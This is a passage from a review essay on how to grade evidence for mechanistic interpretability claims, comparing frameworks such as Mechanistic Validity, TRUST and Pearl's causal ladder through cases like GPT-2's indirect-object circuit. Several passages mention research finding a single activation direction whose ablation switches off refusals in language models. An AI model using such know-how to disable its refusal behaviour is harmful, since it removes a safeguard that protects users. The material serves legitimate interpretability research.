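If both accounts made the evidence about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The framework's example is a circuit that helps a small model complete the documentation of Python functions. The circuit may track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it may copy whatever is at a fixed distance. Prompts on which the two accounts predict different outputs would settle which account is right, but the site reports no such test. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page on underdetermined claims, graders can add the "underdetermined" label at any tier.

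The label fits the group-operations dispute, but it might not have helped when Chughtai and colleagues published the matrix account. A grader can only flag a rival account that somebody has thought of, and nobody had yet proposed the coset account.

The other side verdict is "disconfirmed". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page on disconfirmed claims lists three grounds for it. A prediction may fail, the result may turn out to be an artefact of the measurement, or the thing named in the claim may not be a coherent concept, as when researchers cannot separate a supposed "bias circuit" from the circuit for ordinary knowledge about gender. Disconfirmed does not rank below "proposed", because researchers have learned more from a refuted claim than from an untested one.

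### What the tiers owe to Hill and GRADE

The framework cites two medical sources for its tiers. One is a 1965 lecture by Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal: its strength, consistency and specificity, whether the cause comes first, whether more of the cause brings more of the effect, whether the link is plausible and coherent with other knowledge, whether experiments support it, and whether similar causes have similar effects. Several of these are among the framework's 27 criteria, including consistency, specificity and graded response.

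The framework acknowledges that Hill did not mean the list as a checklist, and credits him with the idea of judging a causal claim's credibility from many considerations together. Yet its rule for moving a claim up works as a checklist, because one unmet condition is enough to stop it. Under Hill's approach, a grader could decide that very strong evidence of one kind made up for a gap elsewhere.

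Mechanistic Validity takes from GRADE the idea that a few named grades, with stated reasons for moving between them, are more useful than a continuous score, but it uses a different procedure. GRADE raters mostly subtract levels for problems, while a claim in Mechanistic Validity starts at the bottom and gains levels by passing tests. When nobody has looked for publication bias, a GRADE rater who has no sign of it leaves the rating alone, but an untested condition in Mechanistic Validity blocks promotion just as a failed one would.

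### The tiers applied to one circuit

GPT-2 Small usually continues the words "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Anna is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. On their account, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others suppress "Tom", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

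Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this circuit goes through all 27 criteria:

| Kind of validity | Pass | Partial | Weak, untested or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Falsifiability; structural plausibility | Minimality; agreement between methods | Task specificity |
| Internal | Necessity; sufficiency | Consistency | Specificity; control of confounds |
| External | Size of effect | Graded response; robustness | Steering; selectivity; other models |
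| Measurement | Separation from a random baseline | Invariance; coverage of the behaviour | Reliability; sensitivity; calibration |
| Interpretive | Level of description stated; evidence suits that level; coherent account | Honesty about scope | Exclusion of alternatives |

The claim can be tested for construct validity because it implies predictions that could fail. For example, a name mover's weights should copy names, and they do. Minimality is harder to judge because the circuit includes backup heads, which do little until someone ablates the main name movers and then take over part of their function. Whether these heads belong in a minimal circuit depends on how one defines "minimal".

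The internal evidence is the strongest. Removing a single name mover, head 9.9, lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, and removing the whole circuit has a much larger effect than removing random heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average, the 26 heads alone recovered 87% of the logit difference, though the figure falls below 50% with other kinds of ablation. There is little evidence on specificity. The case study proposes ablating each of three circuits (for indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and factual recall) and measuring the damage on four tasks, but only one of the twelve combinations has a result.

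The circuit scores lowest on external validity. It works with different names and with the names in either order, but the case study cites no attempt to steer it and no test in a larger model. No one has ablated it at intermediate strengths either, so graders know the effect of removing it completely but not partially.

Measurement has gaps that would be easy to fill. The 87% score has no confidence interval, so the uncertainty could be two percentage points or fifteen, and there is no agreed standard for a good score. On interpretation, the three-stage account is coherent and explains what each group of heads does. But Méloux and colleagues later found other circuits in the same model that reproduce the behaviour about as well with different heads.

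The verdict depends on the conditions of each tier, not on the tally of nine passes, eight partial results and ten gaps. The claim meets all three conditions of tier 2: the ablation beats a random control, the effect is large, and the claim's level is stated. It clearly meets only one of the five conditions of tier 3, sufficiency. Consistency is partial, specificity is untested, and the paper reported neither reliability nor calibration. The circuit therefore stays at "causally suggestive". The case study adds "approaching mechanistically supported", although the rules allow no position between tiers.

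The page on disconfirmed claims rejects a narrower claim about the same heads, that the circuit is sufficient under ablations that keep activations realistic. It does so because of the figure below 50%. The claim that the heads are necessary still stands. As with the invented heart drug, the grade depends on which claim is being assessed. Under its own rules, the framework could also have marked the claim about the 26 heads as underdetermined, because Méloux and colleagues found rival circuits, but the case study only lists those circuits as a weakness.

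Some of the blanks in the case study were already out of date. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2023), reported that the circuit reappears in a larger version of GPT-2. It also reported that the model solves a different task, about the colours of objects, with a circuit that shares about 78% of its attention heads. The first finding would improve the marks for external validity. The second is evidence against task specificity, whereas a blank indicates no evidence.

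Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* page lists 13 verdicts, including this one. Two claims, both about toy models, reach tier 5. The claim about induction heads reaches tier 4, seven claims are at tier 2, and three are at tier 1. None is at tier 3, although other pages of the site put some of the same claims there. So far, the list of missing experiments that comes with each label has been more useful than the label itself. To move the 26-head circuit to a higher tier, for example, researchers would need to put an interval on the 87% and measure how removing the circuit affects other tasks.

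### Five tiers for a method

Sanchez and Yu start from a different worry. Hospitals, insurers and schools use AI systems whose decisions people may need to challenge, and an unreliable explanation is worse than none if it gives false confidence. They therefore want to know which interpretation methods deserve trust before anyone relies on what a method found. The initials of their five tiers spell TRUST:

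- *Task-aligned foundations.* The model predicts well, including for important subgroups; the explanation reflects what the model really does; and it is useful to particular people for a particular task.
- *Rigorous epistemic grounding.* Independent experts can check the method's output efficiently. The best checks are blinded and include negative controls, such as findings chosen at random.
- *Unifying semantic understanding.* Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and people from different professions understand them in the same way. A statistician and a regulator, for example, may read "bias" differently.
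- *Scope transferability.* The method works on dozens of datasets, including some with a known right answer, and its users know where it stops working.
- *Targeted prospective validation.* The method's output suggests an experiment or other action, somebody carries it out, and the result confirms the finding.

At each tier, a method gets a rating of robust, partial or unaddressed. The main case is the iterative random forest, which is not a neural network. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on an answer. The iterative version trains the forest repeatedly, each time favouring the variables that mattered most in the previous round. When two variables keep appearing on the same path through the trees, the method treats them as interacting. It then repeats the analysis on resampled data and keeps only the interactions that recur.

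Sanchez and Yu assess its use in three biological studies, on gene regulation in fruit-fly embryos, RNA splicing in human cells and a disease that thickens the heart muscle. For the first tier, they cite accuracy that matched or beat that of ordinary random forests. In the splicing study, a score on which 1 is perfect rose from 0.44 to 0.51. For the second, heart specialists reviewed candidate gene interactions without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly and which were random or middling. Sanchez and Yu rate this tier partial because the method searched more than a billion possible interactions and experts can review very few. They rate the third tier robust because the results are stable and expressed as plain and/or rules. They rate the fourth partial because three studies and some simulations fall well short of dozens of datasets.

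The fifth rating, robust, is based on two results. In the fly study, experiments confirmed 80% of the 20 leading pairs of interacting factors. In the heart study, laboratory work confirmed four out of five suggested genes or gene pairs. The heart result is the kind of evidence the tier requires, but with only five candidates, the 95% interval for the confirmation rate runs from about 28% to 99%. The experiments that confirmed the fly pairs were already in the literature, so they show that the method can recover known biology, which is useful but is not a prospective test.

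Three methods for language models, or built on them, do less well:

| Method | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative random forest | Robust | Partial | Robust | Partial | Robust |
| Contextual decomposition (CD-T) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
| Spectral Explainer (SPEX) | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial | Unaddressed |
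| Generative causal testing (GCT) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Robust |

CD-T is the only one of the four that finds circuits inside a language model. Researchers applied it to a model that reads pathology reports and scores the severity of prostate cancer. CD-T picks out a stable set of attention heads and then the words those heads attend to most. Urologists found that the words matched the criteria they use. But a set of heads describes the flow of a computation, and nobody has shown that doctors can reliably translate it into a clinical reason. Sanchez and Yu count this against CD-T on the first three tiers. The method does not meet the fifth because its output has not led to any action or safeguard.

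SPEX treats the model as a black box. It hides different combinations of words to find which words matter together. On questions that require facts from several documents, it was 20% more faithful than methods that score each word separately. It outputs and/or combinations of words, which researchers find hard to read. The human annotations used to check SPEX were plain lists of relevant words, so they could not confirm the combinations.

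GCT explains a model that predicts brain activity from text. A language model summarises the phrases that most excite a brain region, for example as "body parts", and then writes a story designed to activate that region. Volunteers' brain responses to the story, measured in a scanner, confirm or refute the summary. GCT therefore reaches a robust fifth tier, although the success rate varied and was generally below 80%. The summary may also be too simple or invented, which weakens the link to what the predictive model computes.

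TRUST's five tiers are better read as separate ratings than as successive steps. GCT is rated robust at the top tier but only partial at every tier below, and the iterative random forest also skips two tiers. If a method had to clear each tier before moving to the next, the random forest would stop at tier 1 and the other three methods would not clear even that one.

An obvious weakness of the ratings is that Yu co-authored the work behind all four methods. The principles of TRUST also grew out of the development of the iterative random forest, the top-rated method. Sanchez and Yu did give some of their own group's tools lower ratings, which lends the scheme some credibility. But they have not yet rated any method from another group, including sparse autoencoders, probes and activation patching, the tools behind most claims about language models.

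### A letter for minimality

Lan and colleagues presented their call for auditing standards at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026. They cite GRADE in one sentence, alongside a reporting standard for gene-expression experiments and a set of programming rules for cars and aircraft, to support the idea that shared guidelines help a field. Their proposal uses none of GRADE's methods. The letter grades appear in an appendix on automated auditing and derive from probabilistic soft logic rather than GRADE.

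Probabilistic soft logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, instead of treating it as simply true or false, and connects statements with weighted rules. A rule incurs a penalty when its "if" part is truer than its "then" part. The program computes the degrees of truth that minimize the total weighted penalty, so when pieces of evidence conflict, the result is a compromise between them.

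Lan and colleagues apply this to minimality, the claim that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. The program takes as input which connections are in the circuit, whether the circuit can do the task, and how much performance drops when each connection is removed. From these it infers how critical and how removable each connection is, and then how minimal the circuit is. The resulting score is compared with a series of cut-offs, from 0.95 and 0.90 down to 0.70 and 0.60, which go with labels from A and A-minus down to D and E. They leave open which label goes with which cut-off, but presumably the highest cut-off is for an A.

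An invented circuit with three connections shows how the score might arise. The circuit can do the task, and removing its connections one at a time lowers performance by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the rules treat whatever is not critical as removable. The connections are then removable to degrees 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and

minimality = 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

This score just reaches the lowest cut-off. If the researcher deletes the third connection and the other two drops stay the same, the score rises to 1 − (0.1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.85, and the grade improves.

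Now suppose that a second set of prompts gives an estimated minimality of 0.9 for the original circuit. If the penalty for a broken rule grows with the square of the gap and the two results have equal weight, the score is 0.75, above the 0.70 cut-off. If the first result has three times the weight, the score is (3 × 0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.675, and the circuit drops a grade. The grade therefore depends on the weights. Lan and colleagues propose learning the weights from data, which would require many circuits whose true minimality is known. One possible source is a benchmark of 86 partly artificial models with known circuits, which they recommend for another purpose.

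An A in this scheme would mean that a circuit has no unnecessary components. Other circuits might still perform the same task, and the researcher might still not understand this one. Lan and colleagues describe such scores as suggestions for people to weigh, and their paper also includes a simple checklist that a language model fills in.

Their fullest example of an audit uses no letter grades. In an imagined study, a model flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the prompts and baselines sound, but the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors conclude that the central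 claim does not hold and that clinicians cannot yet use the study. They ask whether one flaw could have produced the result, as a GRADE rater does when judging risk of bias.

### What exactly gets the grade

| Scheme | What gets the grade | Evidence that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | A claim about one outcome of one treatment | All the relevant studies that reviewers can find | One of four levels of certainty |
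| Mechanistic Validity | A claim about a component, in one model on one task | Tests that the component has passed | One of five tiers, or a side verdict |
| TRUST | A method | Its record across applications | A rating at each of five tiers |
| Lan and colleagues | The minimality of one circuit | Measurements on each connection | A letter |

Mechanistic Validity comes closest to grading the same unit as medicine. Its *Verdict Anatomy* page requires every verdict to name the component, the behaviour, the model and the task, much as GRADE requires a four-part PICO question. But GRADE reviewers search for every relevant study before they rate anything, and the four-step audit procedure on Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site* page (state the construct, see which criteria the evidence addresses, check the reporting, write the verdict) does not include a search. The graders of the 26-head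 circuit could follow every step and still miss the work of Merullo and colleagues.

The two schemes also differ, less visibly, in what a higher grade means. GRADE raters hold the claim fixed and judge how certain it is. In Mechanistic Validity, each higher tier requires a stronger claim, from "this part is involved" to "this part is enough" to "we know what every piece does". For example, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction could switch refusal on and off in every model they tested. A GRADE rater might well rate this modest claim as highly certain. In Mechanistic Validity it would probably stay at tier 2, even if a random direction had no effect, because a single direction cannot produce a refusal without most of the model. A reader who took the tier 2 label, "causally suggestive", as a measure of doubt would therefore underrate the evidence.

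GRADE raters grade a drug's side effects separately from its benefits. Mechanistic Validity combines the two kinds of result. Specificity resembles side effects, and a missing specificity test limits how strong the framework's verdict on the main effect can be.

A TRUST rating resembles the track record of a laboratory test, which a doctor takes into account but which does not settle what is wrong with a given patient. It has no counterpart among GRADE's four levels, and it could not have settled the group-operations dispute, because both sides used much the same methods. A minimality grade is narrower, closer to a single item on a risk-of-bias checklist. Both could inform a verdict on a claim, the TRUST rating by showing how far to trust an experiment and the minimality grade by testing one part of the claim. None of the three proposals explains how to use such ratings to reach a verdict.

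## What does each kind of method entitle an author to claim?

Mechanistic Validity assigns a tier to a claim such as "this direction mediates refusal." An author with limited evidence can instead reword the claim so that it states only what the experiments showed. Two machine-learning position papers from 2026 argue for this approach. One sorts claims by the kind of causal question they answer, and the other asks authors to list the assumptions behind their experiments.

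### Pearl's three rungs

The sorting comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference. Pearl places questions on three rungs of a ladder:

- *Association*, P(y | x): how likely y is when one observes x. What does a symptom reveal about a disease?
- *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)): how likely y is when somebody brings x about. If a patient takes aspirin, will the headache go?
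- *Counterfactual*, P(y_x | x′, y′): how likely y would have been under x, in a case where x′ and y′ happened instead. A patient took nothing and the headache lasted. Would aspirin have cured it?

The symptom and aspirin questions come from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). The first two rungs differ in the "do". People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, so P(headache | aspirin) is high, even though aspirin makes headaches less likely.

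The step from the second rung to the third is harder to see. Suppose that in a large randomised trial half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone else, in which case that patient recovered because of the drug. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because nobody is in both arms. Courts often need to know what would have happened to a particular person, as *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) points out, because liability can depend on whether that person would have stayed healthy without an exposure.

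In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his causal hierarchy because anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer those at the levels below. The reverse does not hold, so evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next level up.

### Refusal on each rung

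*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, using refusal as its example. Let h be a model's activations at some layer and y its response, either refusing or complying.

On the first rung, the researcher observes the model without intervening. A probe that predicts refusal from an activation h shows that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), so knowing h changes the probability of a refusal. On the second rung, the researcher uses ablation, steering or patching to replace h with a chosen value h̃, then compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the usual rate p(y). On the third rung, the researcher takes a single case, such as a disguised request x₀ that the model failed to refuse, and asks which value h̃ would have made the model refuse that same request, so that y_{h←h̃}(x₀) is a refusal.

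| Rung | What the author may write | What the evidence does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new disguised requests |
| Counterfactual | On this run, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

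The limit on the first rung matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues describe a probe that read parts of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. So there was little evidence that BERT used part of speech to predict words, even though a probe could decode it.

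No method in the table justifies the phrase "the refusal mechanism", because "the" implies that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, an "identification gap", in which evidence from the right rung still fits several explanations. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't tell them apart, but a magnet will. Arditi and colleagues' claim about a single refusal direction had this gap, because their ablation was on the right rung but did not rule out other directions.

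Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about the third rung than they need to be. They write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", because a counterfactual requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. That is a serious obstacle in medicine, where a patient cannot both take and not take a drug. But a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the edit, holding any random sampling choices fixed. The two runs then differ only in the edit and its consequences, so the researcher can observe y_{h←h̃}(x₀) directly.

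Two runs still do not show that the edited numbers represent refusal rather than something that usually accompanies it. Showing that requires a causal model of concepts, which the network's weights do not supply. One open question Joshi and colleagues list is when patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual. For now, counterfactuals about concepts look much harder than counterfactuals about activations.

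### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how far published wording matches the ladder. They took 186 claims from 50 papers, published between 2021 and 2026 at the main machine-learning and language conferences, at workshops or as preprints. Each claim got two codes, one for the method and one for the wording:

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
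| 1 | Probes, attention maps, lists of what activates a feature | "predicts", "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | Proofs of uniqueness, tests that a mechanism explains the behaviour fully | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the wording's rung is lower. A paper that trains a probe and reports that the model "encodes" grammatical number has a gap of two.

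Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main coding. The human researchers defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models then repeated the coding and agreed only moderately on the wording.

Of the 185 claims that had a valid score, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. The wording was therefore stronger than the method justified in 53.5% of cases, with a 95% interval from 44% to 63%. In 12 of these cases the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, and counting those as gap-free lowers the share to 47.0%. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the result. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

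These numbers measure what a reader who takes the words at face value might conclude. Hedges did not lower a score, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a judgment of the field. The study does not show that the findings are wrong or that their authors meant the stronger reading.

This warning applies all the more because every method in the sample fell on rung 1 or 2, so any claim with a rung 3 verb had a gap, however good the experiments were. The headline figure is therefore largely a count of verbs such as "encodes" and "computes". Joshi and colleagues also give the example of an unnamed paper that described itself as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. Its wording was one or two rungs above its methods, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Mechanistic Validity places a claim of that kind, about the network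 that adds numbers on a clock face, in its top tier.

Joshi and colleagues also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules put the word on the third rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who followed the checklist could describe a probe's result with "encodes", and the study would score the sentence as a two-rung gap. Readers presumably disagree about the word just as much, which is a good reason to write "is decodable from" instead. Few readers will take that phrase to mean more than the probe showed.

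Careful wording can still be specific. Joshi and colleagues praise a 2024 evaluation of sparse autoencoders by Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger, which tested features by intervention and reported that the autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline". This wording describes how the tool performed without making a claim about what the model does inside.

### What the experiments take for granted

An author can choose the right verb and still omit the assumptions that connect the experiment to the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". Validation means reporting a score, such as the 87% for the 26-head indirect-object circuit. That score cannot distinguish this mechanism from its rivals, which identification requires.

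Lin and Liu take their remedy from economics. An economist who claims that a training course raises wages has to say why it is fair to compare people who took the course with people who didn't. For example, the economist may assume that the two groups did not differ in ways the data don't capture. Readers can then challenge that assumption. Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to adopt the habit of stating assumptions, but not economists' methods.

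They list assumptions for patching, sparse autoencoders, probes and causal abstraction. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple causal model, perhaps with two yes-or-no variables, and search the network for activations that play the role of each variable.

| Method | Usual evidence | What the author also has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The circuit contains every causal pathway; the patch does not wake a dormant parallel one; the metric captures the behaviour in question |
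| Sparse autoencoders | Steering a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own units, not one of many possible sets; they do not split into smaller ones; each stands for one concept; no relevant one is missing |
| Causal abstraction | The simple model and the network align well | The alignment survives interventions; the search found a real match, not a statistical accident |
| Probing with ablation | The ablation changes behaviour | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

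Some of these assumptions have failed in tests. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. They also found that some of the larger autoencoder's features split into combinations of simpler ones. Both results count against calling the features the model's basic units, though steering with a feature can still be useful.

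The assumptions matter for negative results too. If ablating a few neurons changes nothing, the concept may be absent, or it may be spread over many other neurons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets rules for interpreting tests of whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on a particular cue in the prompt. A positive result must pass a control for specificity, and even then it meets only one of the conditions for a causal claim. A negative result supports only the conclusion "not established", because the researcher has tested one intervention at one place and one strength. If several tests each fail a different control, the author may say that the earlier favourable numbers were poor evidence, but not that the model ignores the cue.

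Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see whether authors state such assumptions. None had a section for them, although six discussed some in passing. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three did a partial check. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part. The two that separated them were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, and one person coded all ten, so the counts illustrate a pattern but do not estimate how common it is.

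A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who often disagreed about what counts as disclosure. It also found no paper with a section on assumptions, and it found between 19 and 26 that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. The finding about sections is much weaker than it sounds, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom reveals which sections a paper contains. The evidence about missing sections therefore comes almost entirely from the ten papers in the first audit.

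Lin and Liu ask authors who use causal language to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
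5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

The refusal direction is an example. The strategy is ablation, and one assumption is that no other direction can carry refusal. Researchers could test this by searching for a second direction that also switches refusal off. If the first paper had listed this assumption, its readers would have known that the words "a single direction", which later work called into question, depended on it.

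Lin and Liu's own example is less fair to Wang and colleagues, whose 26-head circuit includes backup heads. These are parallel pathways, which Wang and colleagues found and reported, yet Lin and Liu say they never engaged with that possibility. Wang and colleagues did not explain how the backups limit the claim, which they would have had to do in a numbered list of assumptions.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

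Stating assumptions helps only if readers understand the claim in the same way, and "necessary" and "sufficient", two words common in the field, have no settled meaning. Mechanistic Validity treats an ablation as evidence of necessity, which a claim needs for tier 2, and requires sufficiency for tier 3. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching shows sufficiency, which they place on the second rung, and that necessity requires evidence from the third. After a successful ablation, an author could write "necessary" under the first scheme but not under the second.

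Most of the conflict comes from definitions. Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* page measures necessity as the share of the behaviour that disappears:

necessity = (score of the intact model − score after ablation) ÷ score of the intact model.

A component counts as necessary if ablating it removes more than 10% of the measured behaviour and ablating a random set of the same size removes less than 5%. If ablation lowers a logit difference from 4.0 to 3.4, it removes 15%, and the component counts as weakly necessary. This is a weaker claim than "necessary" makes in ordinary English, because 85% of the behaviour continues without the component.

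Joshi and colleagues define necessity more strictly. They require that y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀), meaning that the output on this particular prompt would have been different without the set of components S. Their coding rules go further and give "no alternative achieves same behaviour" as an example of evidence for necessity. An average loss over many prompts cannot establish either claim.

Their idea of sufficiency, on the other hand, is very weak. An intervention on S is sufficient if it changes the model's average output:

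average of p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x) ≠ average of p(y | x).

A successful ablation meets this condition, so the same experiment can count as evidence of necessity for Mechanistic Validity and of sufficiency for Joshi and colleagues. Mechanistic Validity counts a component as sufficient if it reproduces at least 70% of the behaviour, either when researchers ablate everything else or when they restore the component in a run where the behaviour had failed.

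A third usage is common among people who do patching. They take a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary to maintain the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, labels its two modes the same way. Joshi and colleagues endorse running both tests as a practical step.

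The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. If either of two heads can produce a behaviour alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, so each is sufficient, but corrupting one changes nothing, so neither is necessary. If the behaviour needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys it, so each is necessary, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so neither is sufficient. Which test a component passes depends on how the network is wired, and neither test is a more advanced version of the other.

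Pearl's definitions do not rank necessity and sufficiency either. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives both. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. Both are counterfactuals, so both belong on the third rung. Joshi and colleagues can put sufficiency lower only because they define it as an average effect.

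Mechanistic Validity took the order of its criteria from systems neuroscience. According to its page *The Neuroscience Lens*, that field developed the checklist of necessity, sufficiency and specificity to separate parts that perform a computation from parts that merely take part in it. Sufficiency comes second, according to the *Criterion I2* page, because a component may be necessary only as an input to the real mechanism, as a power cable is to a radio. The page argues that if restoring the component alone brings the behaviour back, the component must be doing the relevant work. That conclusion is too strong when the rest of the model is still running, because the restored component may only be passing a signal to the mechanism.

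Some neuroscientists also question claims of sufficiency. An essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter argues that complex behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only together, and that researchers almost never know the full set. A claim that one group of neurons is sufficient usually comes from a single experiment in which researchers didn't measure downstream effects.

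The order can also keep a head with a backup at tier 1, "proposed", while a head that contributes 15% of some other behaviour reaches tier 2. If two heads can each do a job alone, ablating either one has no effect. Each head then fails the test for necessity and stays at tier 1, even after a restoration experiment has shown that it can produce the behaviour.

Mechanistic Validity partly fixes this with a list of recommended wordings, which work better here than the tiers. It suggests "a capable route, not shown necessary" for a component that is sufficient but not necessary, and "causally implicated, not localized" for one that is necessary but not sufficient. An author can go further and describe the experiment itself in a sentence that means the same under every scheme, such as "ablating these heads with average activations removed 60% of the logit difference".

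### One small circuit, or no smaller one

The strict kind of necessity, in which no alternative would do, takes a lot of work to establish even with unlimited access to the model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They gave a model two prompts, a base and a donor, that call for different answers. At the last word of the base prompt, they replaced the outputs of a few attention heads with those from the donor run. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the donor's answer. A set of heads "suffices" if swaps succeed more often than a chosen threshold, such as 90%.

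To show that at most three heads suffice, a researcher needs to find only one set of three or fewer that works. Suppose a set must succeed in at least 90% of swaps to qualify, and the researcher accepts a 5% risk of error. A set just below that threshold would succeed 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so a set that never fails can pass after 29 swaps. Halving the distance between a set's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

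To show that no smaller set suffices, the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. A set that almost never works can be ruled out quickly, because one that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. But there are many sets to test. He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all the single heads in a model, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs, which numbered from 56,280 to 165,600 depending on the model.

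With both halves, they could state the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling the capitals of countries, the smallest circuit had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three heads in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family. All three models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

Both halves depend on interventions, so Pearl's ladder puts them on the same rung, but they differ in logical form. One example is enough to show that some small set suffices, while showing that no smaller set suffices means ruling out every smaller set. Calling a set "the circuit" requires even more evidence, because other sets of the same size might also work. A model with 56,280 pairs of heads has about 6.3 million sets of three. Ruling out all but one, at two interventions per set, would take more than 12 million interventions.

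A more modest claim is that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested this and two other criteria on six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, and circuits found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Checking a 26-head circuit for unnecessary heads, one at a time, takes 26 comparisons. Passing that check does not show that the circuit is the smallest possible, because a different set of fewer heads might perform the same task.

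Even an exact circuit size depends on what "suffices" means. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, three heads suffice under He and colleagues' swapping test with a 90% threshold, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26. The results do not conflict, because the tests required different things of the heads. The swapping test keeps the rest of the model working, so the three heads only have to deliver an answer that other parts have computed. Wang and colleagues' heads had to produce the answer with everything else replaced by averages.

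The usual shortcut is to score many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report that the best one clears the threshold. He and colleagues tested this on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The shortcut accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Their own procedure accepted none in 3,600 trials. They also certified that there is a direction whose removal stops most refusals, which was easy to certify because, again, it takes only one example.

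## Does an intervention always outweigh a correlation?

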